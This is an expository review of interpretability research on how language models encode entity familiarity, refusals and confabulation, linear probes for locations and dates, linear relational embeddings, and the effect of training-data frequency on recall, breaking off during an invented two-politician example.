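Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found the opposite default in Qwen3-1.7B. Kazei asked the model 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema. Some were about well-known facts, others were about obscure ones, and the largest group was about matters dated after the model's training data ended. The model got 235 right and 402 wrong, and declined 147. All the refusals were in the last group, where nearly every question names a year. On 153 questions about obscure earlier facts, the model gave 102 wrong answers and never declined.

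Qwen3-1.7B therefore seems to attempt an answer unless something like a recent date stops it. This does not directly test entity recognition, because a question can name only familiar things and still ask for an obscure fact. For example, when Kazei asked who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, the model confidently named the wrong actor.

Kazei then searched an SAE with 32,768 features for markers of the two kinds of failure. One feature was active on every refusal and on 49% of wrong answers. It raises the probability of "As", which begins nearly all the model's refusals ("As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023 …"). Steering along this feature made "As" the most likely first word on all 30 wrongly answered questions tested, but only about a third of the full responses became refusals. The rest continued from "As" into an answer. Forcing the model to begin with "As", without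 changing its hidden states, had about the same effect. The feature controls how the reply opens, and there is little sign that it represents ignorance of the subject.

Steering the model to suppress refusal, using a refusal direction found with a probe, turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers at the strongest setting. It left 93% of correct answers correct. Suppressing refusal thus did not uncover facts that the model had stored but not stated.

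Kazei found no comparable feature for invented answers. The features most associated with wrong answers concerned topics, phrasing and formatting. Kazei concludes that the model invents an answer when its ordinary answering process runs without the necessary fact, and that the hidden state doesn't have to contain any sign that the answer is invented. This is plausible, but the SAE came from the base model and captured only about half the variance in the chat model's states, so it could have missed such a sign.

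Kazei attributes the difference in defaults to training after the base model. Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the questions about later matters that it didn't answer correctly, and Llama 3's developers report training their models to decline questions they would otherwise get confidently wrong. Kazei also says that Gemma 2 declines by default, like Claude 3.5 Haiku, but Ferrando and colleagues don't claim this, and their results fit it poorly. If recognition mainly worked by suppressing a default refusal, boosting the known-entity feature should have reduced refusals a lot, but it had little effect. Removing the unknown-entity direction had a large effect, which suggests that an unfamiliar name actively contributes to refusal in Gemma 2.

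### Familiarity in models that never decline

Hidden states can register familiarity even in models whose behavior never reflects it. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested twelve chat models on 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, along with 240 invented names. The models came from Bielik, a family built for Polish; PLLuM, which includes Llama and Mistral models trained further on Polish text; and Gemma 4 and Qwen3, which have no special focus on Polish. The real entities came in equal numbers from ten popularity levels, based on a year of Polish Wikipedia page views.

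For each name, Brzezinka asked "Who is …?" or "What is …?" in Polish and recorded the state on the final token of the question, before the model wrote anything. Unlike the state at the last name token, this state can also reflect the rest of the question. A linear probe learned to separate the most popular real entities from the invented ones. In a separate test on the largest model of each family, using names left out of the probe's training, the probe ranked a random real name above a random invented one 86% to 93% of the time.

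The probe's score could also track how familiar the real entities were, but how well it did so varied greatly between models. The table gives the rank correlation between the score and page views, which is 1 if both give the same order and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Model | Correlation with page views | Correct answers on the most popular tenth | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bielik-11B | 0.57 | 68% | none |
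| PLLuM-12B | 0.28 | 43% | none |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.11 | 16% | none |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.09 | 25% of those it answered | 52–64% for people, 3% for cities |

Training on Polish text explains part of the pattern. Brzezinka also tested the models that two PLLuM models were built from, which have the same architecture and size. From the original model to the PLLuM model, the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one pair and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. Model size doesn't explain the pattern, since Qwen3 barely improved between 1.7 and 14 billion weights. When one politician is better known than another, a comparison of the two inside a model will probably show a difference in familiarity, and the size of that difference will depend on the model's training text.

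The table also shows that familiarity and refusal are separate. Bielik has the most finely graded familiarity signal but never declines to answer. Gemma 4 often declines questions about people but rarely declines those about cities, which looks more like caution about biographies than a response to what it knows.

The signal did not depend much on the language of the question. Brzezinka switched the question to English but left the names unchanged. Probes trained in one language kept 96% to 101% of their accuracy in the other when tested on the same entities. On new entities, they kept 98% to 100% of it in Bielik but only 74% to 93% in Gemma 4.

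Gemma-4-12B was the only model that produced refusals, so Brzezinka tested whether steering could change them. Brzezinka subtracted the model's average internal state for obscure and invented athletes from its average for well-known ones, and steered along the difference at layer 30. Steering away from familiarity raised refusals on well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering towards it reduced refusals on obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent but made-up biographies for them. Steering with random vectors of the same length produced no refusals and mostly made the text incoherent.

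This extends the Gemma 2 result to a newer model and shows a much stronger effect when steering towards "known". But the intervention changed the state at every position while the model was writing, and each group had only 42 athletes. The experiment shows that the direction can control refusal, but not that the model's own familiarity signal does so in ordinary runs. A second direction, at layer 44, could also reduce refusals on unfamiliar names. It was nearly perpendicular to the first, which suggests that refusal is partly separate from recognition.

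### Knowledge, frequency or a plausible name

A feature or probe that separates known from unknown entities might detect something other than knowledge, because famous names appear often in the training text and may also look more realistic than invented names.

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether their features merely reflect how predictable a name's tokens are. Over a large sample of web text, they compared each feature's activation with the probability that the model had given to the current token. The correlations were at most 0.067, which they call negligible. This is weaker evidence than it seems for the known-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B, because that feature is active on only 0.6% of tokens and so can't correlate strongly with anything measured on all of them. Even if the tokens that activate it were a full standard deviation more predictable than the rest, the correlation for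 a simple on-off feature would be only about 0.08. The unknown-entity feature's correlation was zero, which is better evidence, though the tokens that activate such features did tend to be somewhat less predictable. A comparison restricted to names would be a stronger test.

Brzezinka tested the plausibility of names more directly. The invented names followed Polish word formation and matched the real ones in number of tokens. A classifier that saw only short sequences of letters still ranked a real name above an invented one in 79% of cases. The probes did better, at 86% to 93%, but much of the distinction can evidently be made from spelling alone. Spelling is less likely to explain the gradient in Bielik, because that correlation covers only real entities.

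Frequency is harder to separate from knowledge, because models tend to know more about entities that appear more often in their training text. In Bielik-11B and Qwen3-14B, the familiarity score helped predict wrong answers even after Brzezinka accounted for page views and entity type, so the score contains information that page views don't. But page views measure how many people look an entity up now, not how often its name occurred in the training text, and the extra information could just be a better record of that frequency. The Qwen result is also based on very few successes, as the model answered mostly correctly for only 7 of 240 entities.

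A model can recognize an entity and still answer a question about it incorrectly. Brzezinka's earlier study of Bielik found that a familiarity signal separated well-known from invented entities almost perfectly, but was much less useful for predicting whether an answer would be right. Ferrando and colleagues found a different feature that helps predict errors in an older chat model, Gemma 2B. Just before the answer, this feature was more active for a wrong answer than for a correct one in about 73% of cases. In ordinary text, it responded to statements that something is undisclosed or still under investigation.

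How well a model's state predicts whether it answers correctly also varies between families. Kazei compared probes with classifiers given only the question. In Qwen3-1.7B, the probe was 2.4 percentage points better on the set of 784 questions, a difference within the noise. In Llama 3.2 3B, on two other collections of factual questions, it was 21 to 25 points better, and most of that advantage remained after Kazei removed the refusals.

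None of these studies varied how much a model knows about an entity while keeping fixed how often the entity's name appears in the training text. A study could do this by comparing people whom the text describes in detail with people whose names appear equally often, but only in lists of results or signatories.

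## Which facts about an entity can be read off by a linear map?

A familiarity signal indicates whether a model can recall facts about an entity, but it doesn't contain the facts. To test whether a hidden state also encodes a fact such as where Lisbon is or which sport an athlete plays, researchers try to read it off with a *linear map*, which multiplies the hidden state by a fixed table of weights and may add a constant. The output can be a number, such as a latitude, or a vector that the model's output layer converts into a word. If the same map gives the right answer for many entities that weren't used to fit it, the model probably encodes that kind of fact in a similar way for all of them.

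### Places and dates

The best-known test of numerical facts used Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected the names of 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD. They also collected places in the United States and New York City, creative works and news headlines. They ran each name through the model, recorded the hidden state at its last token, and fitted a linear probe by *ridge regression*:

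Ŵ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

Each row of A is the hidden state for one entity, and the same row of Y gives its latitude and longitude, or its year. The formula finds the weights Ŵ that minimize the squared error plus a penalty on large weights, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty matters because a hidden state in the largest model has 8,192 numbers, so a probe can easily memorize its training data.

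The researchers measured the probe's accuracy on new entities with R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that predicts the average for every entity scores 0. For comparison, they trained a small neural network, which can also find nonlinear relationships.

| Predicted from states in Llama-2-70b | R², linear probe | R², neural network |
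| --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinates of places worldwide | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Coordinates of US places | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Death years of historical figures | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Publication dates of headlines | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The neural network hardly improved on the linear probe, so a linear map can recover nearly all of what the states encode about location and time. But its predictions are still rough, since an R² of 0.91 leaves a typical error of about 30% of the data's standard deviation (√0.09 = 0.3). Predictions were worst for New York City, as the researchers expected, because its data includes many obscure schools, churches and public housing blocks.

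Accuracy rose over the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and larger models did better. Asking for the location, as in "What is the latitude and longitude of …", made little or no difference, so the model apparently computes a place's rough location whenever it reads the name. But putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy.

### Does the map belong to the model or to the probe?

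A probe can predict latitude with a high R² even if the model encodes only which country a place is in. If the model had a separate direction for each country, the probe could give the France direction a weight of 46, the Finland direction a weight of 64, and so on, then add up the results. It would predict a latitude of 46 degrees for every French town, but it would still score well because most of the variation in latitude around the world is between countries. The probe would have learned those latitudes from the coordinates used to train it, not from the model.

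Gurnee and Tegmark raised this objection and tested it by leaving out all the places in one country at a time. If the model encodes only countries, a probe trained without Italy can't learn a weight for the Italian direction, and its predictions for Italian places should be close to random.

The predictions were scored by *proximity error*. For Rome, this is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to Rome's true position than Rome's own predicted position is. Random predictions give 0.5. In Llama-2-70b, the average error was 0.071 when the linear map's training data included other places in the same country and 0.164 when it didn't.

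When a country was left out of the probe's training data, the probe's error more than doubled but stayed far below chance. The probe tended to place the missing country in the right direction from the center of the map, but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark interpret this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe learns to convert into latitude and longitude.

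"Weak" seems right, because a model could place Italy near Spain and Switzerland without any coordinates, using features for regions that cross borders, such as the Mediterranean or the Alps. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a hierarchy of such features could explain the result. Within New York City, the probe did little better than chance on a borough left out of its training data, with an error of 0.433.

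The probe did better on the same test with dates. When a whole century of historical figures was left out of training, its error rose only from 0.115 to 0.119. The test is also easier for dates, because most centuries have a neighbor on each side in the training data and the probe only has to interpolate between them.

### Changing a date inside the model

To test whether the model uses this information, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe. One neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7b had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts that named a work and its creator and ended with "was written in 19". Llama 2 splits years into single digits, so the next token gives the decade. Holding the neuron at different values changed the model's top prediction for each of the works they tried,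 which were one song, one film and one book.

This steers a numerical attribute, but on a very small scale, and like other steering results it doesn't show that the model normally relies on the neuron.

The researchers also set individual neurons to zero and searched Wikipedia text for the predictions that worsened most. For one location-related neuron, these included the final word of a phrase describing Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in "Europe". This suggests that the model uses the neuron in ordinary text, although the worst-affected cases don't show how much it matters on average.

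### Years in other languages and date formats

Newer models also arrange years roughly in a line, at least in some languages. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied open models including the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. They wrote dates from 1990 to 2024 in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa, in three formats, including "2023-07-03" and "03 July 2023". For each language, they averaged the hidden states for each year and fitted a linear regression that predicts the year. The dates appear in the text, so the model doesn't have to recall them from an entity's name as it does with a death year.

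In Qwen3, the years formed an irregular path at the input. By layer 21, the path was nearly straight in English, German and Chinese, which all have plenty of training text, but it was still bent in Hausa. The web collection that Bhatia and colleagues use to compare languages contains 300 gigabytes of English and only 0.3 gigabytes of Hausa.

It is less clear whether years still lie along a straight line when the date format changes, because Bhatia and colleagues report their results by language rather than by format. They also didn't fit a probe on one language and apply it to another, so the years could lie along a straight line in both English and Chinese, but in different directions.

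The regression results also need some caution, because a linear regression can fit almost any ordering of only 35 years when each internal state contains thousands of numbers. The paper describes no separate test years. Still, across models, the fit correlated with how well they answered questions about dates and times, at 0.77 in English and 0.75 in Chinese but only 0.10 in Hausa. Bhatia and colleagues note that these correlations don't show that a better fit makes a model better with dates.

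### From a subject to an answer

Most facts about entities, such as an occupation or a headquarters, are words or names rather than numbers like coordinates and years. Researchers describe such a fact as a *subject* (Miles Davis), a *relation* (plays the instrument) and an *object* (trumpet). In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) asked whether one linear map per relation can take the model from any subject to its object. They called the map a *linear relational embedding* (LRE), a term from earlier work on neural networks.

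Let s be the hidden state at the last token of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and let c be the rest of the prompt. Let o be the final-layer state from which the model predicts "trumpet". All the computation in between is some complicated function F:

o = F(s, c)

Close to a particular subject s₀, a smooth function is nearly linear, so a first-order Taylor approximation describes it well:

F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + J(s − s₀) = Js + [F(s₀, c) − Js₀]

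J is the *Jacobian* of F at s₀, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th output number changes as the j-th input number changes. The bracket doesn't depend on s, so the approximation is a matrix times s plus a constant.

An approximation around Miles Davis might not work for a guitarist. Hernandez and colleagues therefore computed it for eight subjects of the relation and averaged:

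W = mean of Jᵢ

b = mean of [F(sᵢ, cᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ]

LRE(s) = βWs + b

The factor β corrects for slopes that are too shallow. In GPT-J, switching between two countries changed the output for their capitals about four times as much as W predicted. The researchers used β = 2.25 for all relations in that model. An LRE takes W from the model's own slopes, whereas a probe's weights are fitted to correct answers.

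They evaluated each LRE in two ways:

- *Faithfulness* is the share of new subjects for which the LRE and the full model give the same top token. It measures agreement with the model, whether or not the model is right.
- *Causality* tests the map in reverse. To make the model say "guitar" for Miles Davis, the researchers took the output o′ for a guitarist and computed Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o). They then added Δs to the state for Miles Davis and ran the rest of the model. Causality is the share of such edits after which the new object is the top prediction.

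In practice, they replaced W⁻¹ with an approximate inverse that uses only the strongest directions of W, because the exact inverse magnifies noise in the weak ones.

### An example by hand

Suppose a toy model completes "[firm] is headquartered in" with "Paris" or "Munich", and each of its hidden states consists of two numbers, x and y. The model computes F(x, y) = (x², y) and answers "Paris" if the first output is larger and "Munich" if the second is.

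The slope of x² is 2x, so the Jacobian has 2x and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. We take two reference firms, Danone at (1, 0) and Siemens at (0, 1).

- At Danone, the slopes are 2 and 1. The constant is (1, 0) − (2, 0) = (−1, 0).
- At Siemens, the slopes are 0 and 1. The constant is (0, 1) − (0, 1) = (0, 0).

The average slopes are both 1, and the average constant is (−0.5, 0). With β = 1, LRE(x, y) = (x − 0.5, y). We can now try this map on three other firms.

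| Firm | State | Model's output | LRE's output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BNP Paribas | (1.2, 0.3) | (1.44, 0.3), Paris | (0.7, 0.3), Paris |
| Allianz | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.04, 0.9), Munich | (−0.3, 0.9), Munich |
| Air Liquide | (−1, 0.2) | (1, 0.2), Paris | (−1.5, 0.2), Munich |

Two of the three answers agree, so faithfulness is 67%. To make the model answer "Paris" for Allianz, we subtract Allianz's output from BNP Paribas's, which gives (1.4, −0.6). W leaves vectors unchanged here, so Δs is also (1.4, −0.6), and the edited state is (1.6, 0.3). The model turns this into (2.56, 0.3) and answers "Paris".

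The same method fails to move Air Liquide to Munich. With the output for Allianz as the target, Δs is (−0.96, 0.7) and the edited state is (−1.96, 0.9). The model then outputs about (3.84, 0.9), which is still Paris. The curve slopes in opposite directions near Air Liquide and at Danone, so the edit raises the first coordinate of the output instead of lowering it.

### Which relations fit

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations covering more than 10,000 facts, mainly in GPT-J, and evaluated each LRE only on facts that the model got right. Faithfulness was above 60% for 48% of the relations. It was 84% for "The capital of … is", 78% for the sport a person plays and 41% for "… works professionally as a". Causality was higher for all three, at 94%, 90% and 55%.

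Linear maps work much better for some relations than for others. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) report in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* that linear maps in the original experiments could approximate over 80% of cases for a country's largest city but under 30% for a star's constellation. They link such differences to how often the subject and object occur together in the training text. For a company's CEO, none of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried exceeded 6%.

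The results also fit the account of recall in which early layers add facts to the state on a name. An LRE computed from the name's initial vector, before any layer had processed it, did much worse. For the sport relation, the map worked from about layer 7 to layer 17, then failed. When Hernandez and colleagues removed the words "plays the sport of", so that the answer came directly after the name, the map kept working in later layers. They suggest that the state on a name first gains facts and later comes to encode a prediction of the next word.

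An LRE can recover a fact from the model's hidden state even when the model doesn't output it. Each of 11,891 prompts contained a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", followed by the start of the same sentence. GPT-J's top prediction was the true answer only 2% of the time. The LRE, applied to the hidden state at the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first in 54% of cases and among the top three in 71%.

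### Retests on newer models

In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurements on OLMo-3-7B, an open model from 2025, for the 28 relations whose subjects are names. They found the same wide spread.

| Relation | Faithfulness | Average number of subjects per answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person's native language | 0.92 | 30.6 |
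| Country's largest city | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| Country's capital | 0.88 | 1.0 |
| Person's occupation | 0.71 | 26.5 |
| Company's headquarters | 0.54 | 4.1 |
| Star's constellation | 0.47 | 11.7 |
| Country's currency | 0.40 | 1.3 |
| Person's father | 0.07 | 1.0 |
| Company's CEO | 0.05 | 1.0 |

Occupation and constellation score higher than in GPT-J, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and β for each relation using the same subjects they later tested on, so their scores are somewhat too high. The figures for largest cities and capitals are also based on very few countries.

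These experiments don't show how linearly a model encodes a politician's office or actual birthplace. The collection has no relation for the office a person holds. Its "name birthplace" relation has a faithfulness of 0.97, but Hernandez and colleagues class it as an implicit bias. It concerns the birthplace that a name suggests, and a model can associate a name with a country without knowing where any particular person with that name was born.

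### What a good score can hide

Both studies count an answer as correct if its first token matches, which can make a score meaningless. For the university a person attended, OLMo-3's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. An LRE that always outputs this token would match the model in all 54 cases without identifying any university. The relation between a landmark and its continent had a faithfulness of 0.92, but Merullo and colleagues dropped it from their own study because 74% of the answers were Antarctica.

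Birth years are a more extreme case. Rohweder and colleagues first got a perfect faithfulness score for US presidents' birth years, but only because OLMo-3 splits " 1743" into a space, "174" and "3", and the LRE and the model both predicted the space. When the researchers moved the space into the prompt, faithfulness fell to 0.74. The first token then gives only the decade, and the relation covers just 19 presidents. Still, the result suggests that an approximate birth year can be read linearly from a famous person's name, as a death year can in Llama 2.

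The largest-city result is also less impressive than it looks, because nine of the 18 countries that the collection includes under both capitals and largest cities have a capital that is also the largest city. A map that returned each country's most prominent city would do well on both relations. Rohweder and colleagues therefore tested the LREs on 22 countries, including Australia, Brazil and Kazakhstan, whose capital and largest city differ and for which OLMo-3 correctly named both. At a fixed layer and β, the LRE for each relation reproduced only 12 of the 22 answers.

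For each relation, the LRE was right on seven of the nine countries from the original collection but only five of the 13 added ones, which are rarer in text. For some of the added countries, it repeated the country's own name or gave a famous city associated with it, such as Paris for Morocco. Anyone comparing how linearly a model encodes facts about two states should expect such differences when one is mentioned less often.

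### What a poor score leaves open

A model can state a fact correctly even when its LRE, a single linear map applied to the name's state at one layer, fails to reproduce it. GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of dozens of companies, but no linear method scored above 6% at reproducing its answers. The model may compute the answer with a nonlinear function, or it may draw on the name at several layers, as Hochman and colleagues found it often does. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that when the answers are names of people or companies, there may be too many possibilities for one layer to encode linearly.

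A failed LRE also doesn't rule out every other linear map. In the toy example, y is above 0.5 for both Munich firms and below 0.5 for all three Paris firms, so a probe that read only y would sort all five correctly, including Air Liquide. The LRE got Air Liquide wrong because the slopes at Danone and Siemens poorly approximated the curve elsewhere. Hernandez and colleagues fit ordinary linear regressions for comparison, but used only eight examples for each. CEOs are especially hard to probe for, because almost every firm has a different one and a classifier can't learn an answer from a single example.

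A low score can also occur because the model associates the name with the wrong entity, even if the map works. For the star "rho01 Cnc", Rohweder and colleagues found that OLMo-3's state most strongly suggested "machining" and "manufacturing", since CNC also refers to computer-controlled machine tools. For Rolf Thommessen, whom the collection lists as an actor, the top suggestion was the beginning of "whistleblower" or a similar word, apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for its whistleblowing services.

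### Separate relations or general associations?

In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied the LRE for each relation to the subjects of every other relation. They concluded that LREs extract broad properties shared by several relations, rather than each encoding a distinct relation. They could also compress a whole set of LREs heavily with little loss of accuracy. Both results count against treating a good LRE for capitals as evidence that the model has a special mechanism for looking up capitals.

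Rohweder and colleagues split each LRE into a part that depends on the subject, βWs, and a constant, b. When they combined the constant for capitals with the subject part for largest cities, the result still recovered 12 capitals, as many as the original LRE. The reverse combination recovered eight largest cities instead of 12, and the constants alone recovered none. So the constant mostly determines which attribute the map recovers, and W supplies information about the country that can be used for more than one attribute. The parts are not fully interchangeable, since the map recovered only six capitals with a subject part taken from a prompt about currencies.

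If W mainly picks up what stands out about a subject, we should be able to predict which relations are linear without considering the relations themselves. Rohweder and colleagues tested this with the prompt "[name] is known for". They averaged the model's Jacobians for several entities of the same type, such as countries. They then took the state for a new entity, subtracted what the others had in common, and multiplied the result by the average Jacobian. This ranked the words that the model associates with that entity in particular, which for Russia might include "vodka" and "Kremlin".

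Relations for which the model's answers to factual questions ranked higher on this list tended to have more faithful LREs, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across the 28 relations in OLMo-3. In six other models, including Gemma 2 9B and two Qwen models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. In Qwen3 8B, however, converting the entity's state directly into words, without Jacobians, predicted faithfulness better, with a correlation of 0.79.

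Rohweder and colleagues conclude that a fact is linearly accessible to the extent that the entity's name readily brings it to mind. This would explain why a footballer's sport is easy to read off and his mother's name is not. The explanation works less well for relations with only a few possible answers. Hardly anyone is "known for" their gender or their university, yet both relations had more faithful LREs than the ranking predicted, because their answers had few likely first tokens. The finding is a correlation across 28 relations, and within a single relation the ranking poorly predicted which facts the LRE would get right.

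## How does the number of mentions in training affect an entity's representation?

The LREs for capitals and largest cities did worse on countries that are mentioned less often in text. Yet even a rarely mentioned country appears far more often than most people and firms. A president's name might occur several hundred thousand times in a model's training text, and a deputy minister's only a few hundred. This difference affects both which facts the model can recall about each person and how it represents them.

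### Counting facts rather than names

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many training documents mention both the entity in a question and the correct answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

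The counts are rough. When the researchers read a sample of 300 of these documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question. Questions about rare facts might also simply be harder, but human annotators did best on the questions with the fewest documents. (They had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so the comparison is imperfect.)

Stronger evidence comes from retraining. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on a large web collection, then trained another after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, while both models did poorly on questions that had few. The deletions removed about 30% of the text and shortened training accordingly, which probably explains some of the drop, but the documents evidently cause much of the recall.

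How often the training text mentions an entity predicts a model's accuracy on questions about it less well than how often the text mentions the entity together with the answer. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) confirmed this with better counts in *LMEnt*. They annotated which entity each name, pronoun or description in English Wikipedia refers to, then trained models of up to a billion weights on that text. In their largest model, the number of passages containing both subject and answer predicted accuracy better than page views or the count for either entity alone.

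However, frequency doesn't fully explain which facts a model learns. Between checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), the model forgot about 5% of the facts whose subject and answer had appeared together more than 1,000 times. It learned about 8% of the facts whose subject and answer had appeared together ten times or fewer. Among the most frequent facts, the ones it answered correctly also had a larger share of passages that named both entities instead of using "he" or "the 47th president". Gottesman and colleagues did not test whether naming entities explicitly improves learning.

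Few companies publish their training text, so most studies use a stand-in for how often an entity is mentioned. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) used Wikipedia page views, which correlated with accuracy at roughly 0.4 in GPT-3 and about 0.1 in a much smaller model. Other studies count citations or database entries. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that research on rare knowledge often uses incompatible definitions, so an entity that is rare in one study may be fairly well known by the standards of another.

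### Recall in models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models still recall less about rare entities, but they have often stored the facts they fail to recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They called a fact *encoded* if a model could usually supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. They called it *known* if the model could usually answer each of four questions about it without the passage. Two of these questions reversed the fact by asking for its subject.

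GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results on facts from the least and most viewed Wikipedia pages when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning first.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Least viewed fifth | Most viewed fifth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Encoded facts also known | 63.3% | 84.6% |

Letting the model reason before answering helped most with the rare facts. It raised the figures in the second row by 20.1 points for the least viewed pages and 11.3 for the most viewed, which narrowed the gap between them to 12.5 points.

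The test for whether a fact is encoded is less strict than the test for whether it is known, since a model needs to pass only one of two tasks for the first but all four questions for the second. The passage, typically about 100 words long, might also help a model infer an answer it has not stored, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. The reported share of facts that models have stored but can't retrieve is therefore probably somewhat too high. This overestimate matters less when comparing rare and popular facts, because both went through the same tests.

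The effect also varies between models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured an entity's popularity by the number of statements about it in Wikidata. GPT-5.4 produced 34% of the relevant facts for the least popular group of entities and 47% for the most popular, but the share of its statements that were correct fell from 69% to 62%. Both shares rose for DeepSeek V3.2. Llama 4 Scout produced only about 9% of the facts at every level of popularity.

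### Frequency and linear maps

Merullo and colleagues asked whether frequency also affects how a model represents a fact. They used two OLMo models from 2024, with one and seven billion weights, because the Allen Institute for AI has published their training text and the means to reconstruct its order. The researchers could therefore count occurrences in the text each model had been trained on by any point in training.

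They searched about two trillion tokens for 10,488 subjects and objects, such as "France" and "Paris". The search took about a day on 900 processors. The *co-occurrence count* of a pair is the number of training sequences that contain both terms, where a training sequence is the stretch of text that a model processes at once. For GPT-J, whose training sequences they could not reconstruct, they counted the documents that contain both terms instead.

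They then took 25 factual relations from Hernandez and colleagues' collection and excluded the one about landmarks and continents. For each of the remaining 24, they fitted an LRE at eight training checkpoints between 41 billion and two trillion tokens. They judged the LREs mainly by causality, the share of successful edits, because early checkpoints often repeat one answer, which inflates faithfulness.

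As with recall, how often two names appear together matters more for causality than how often either name appears. Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the average co-occurrence count of a relation's subjects and objects, compared with 0.66 for the count of the subjects alone and 0.59 for the count of the objects alone.

Above a certain average count, causality averaged more than 0.9, which Merullo and colleagues treat as nearly perfectly linear.

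| Model | Average co-occurrences per pair |
| --- | --- |
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

In the OLMo models, how early in training a relation reached this level made little difference. A relation with enough co-occurrences after 41 billion tokens was very likely to have a good LRE already. Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish this.

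These thresholds are averages over a whole relation, not requirements for a single entity. A few famous pairs can raise the average far above the count for most other pairs. Some relations below the threshold also had good LREs, so reaching it is not strictly necessary.

Models sometimes recalled facts accurately even when the subject and object appeared together too rarely in training for a good LRE. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average, yet OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given five examples in the prompt. The LRE for this relation had a causality of 44%.

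Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because retraining the models with altered frequencies was too expensive. Frequent relations may differ from rare ones in other ways that favor a linear map. Frequency may also partly explain Rohweder and colleagues' finding that LREs work better for facts that a name readily brings to mind, since a name is likely to bring to mind the facts that often appear beside it.

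### Estimating frequency from inside the model

If frequent facts tend to have better linear maps, the quality of a map might reveal how often a name occurred in text that nobody outside the company can inspect. Merullo and colleagues tested this in three steps:

1. For each pair, such as John Lennon and the Beatles, they measured how well the LRE for "lead singer of" led from the subject to the object, and how often edits could make the model produce that object.
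2. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the object's count from these measurements.
3. They tested it on a relation left out of its training.

About 70% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count. The average error was 2.1 in natural log units, or a factor of about eight. A second random forest, which used only the model's accuracy and the probability it gave the right answer, had an average error of 4.2, or a factor of about 67. So the LRE contains information about frequency that the answers alone don't. But the method was barely better than a constant guess at predicting how often the subject and object appeared together.

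The researchers also trained the predictor on one model and applied it to another, adjusting for the total amount of training text. The table shows the share of object counts that the predictor estimated to within a factor of ten.

| Predictor | OLMo to GPT-J | GPT-J to OLMo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LRE measurements | 65% | 49% |
| Answer probability and accuracy | 42% | 41% |
| Always guessing the average | 31% | 41% |

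The transfer from OLMo to GPT-J is useful, but the advantage in the other direction is small compared with the variation between tests (about 12 points). Some individual predictions are also very poor:

| Subject and object | Predicted count of the object in GPT-J's training text | True count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Menangle Park, Australia | 2,986,989 | 3,582,602 |
| Arcturus, Boötes | 974,550 | 2,817 |
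| Prince William, Princess Diana | 5,826 | 27,094 |
| Prince Harry, Princess Diana | 131 | 27,094 |

The last two rows show estimates of the same name's frequency. The estimate changes by a factor of 44 depending on which of Diana's sons the researchers start from, so a single pair is a poor way to estimate how often a politician occurs in the training text.

### A president and a deputy minister

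Suppose a model's training text contains the following counts for two invented politicians.

| | President | Deputy minister |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | 400,000 | 300 |
| Name with country | 150,000 | 200 |
| Name with party | 20,000 | 12 |
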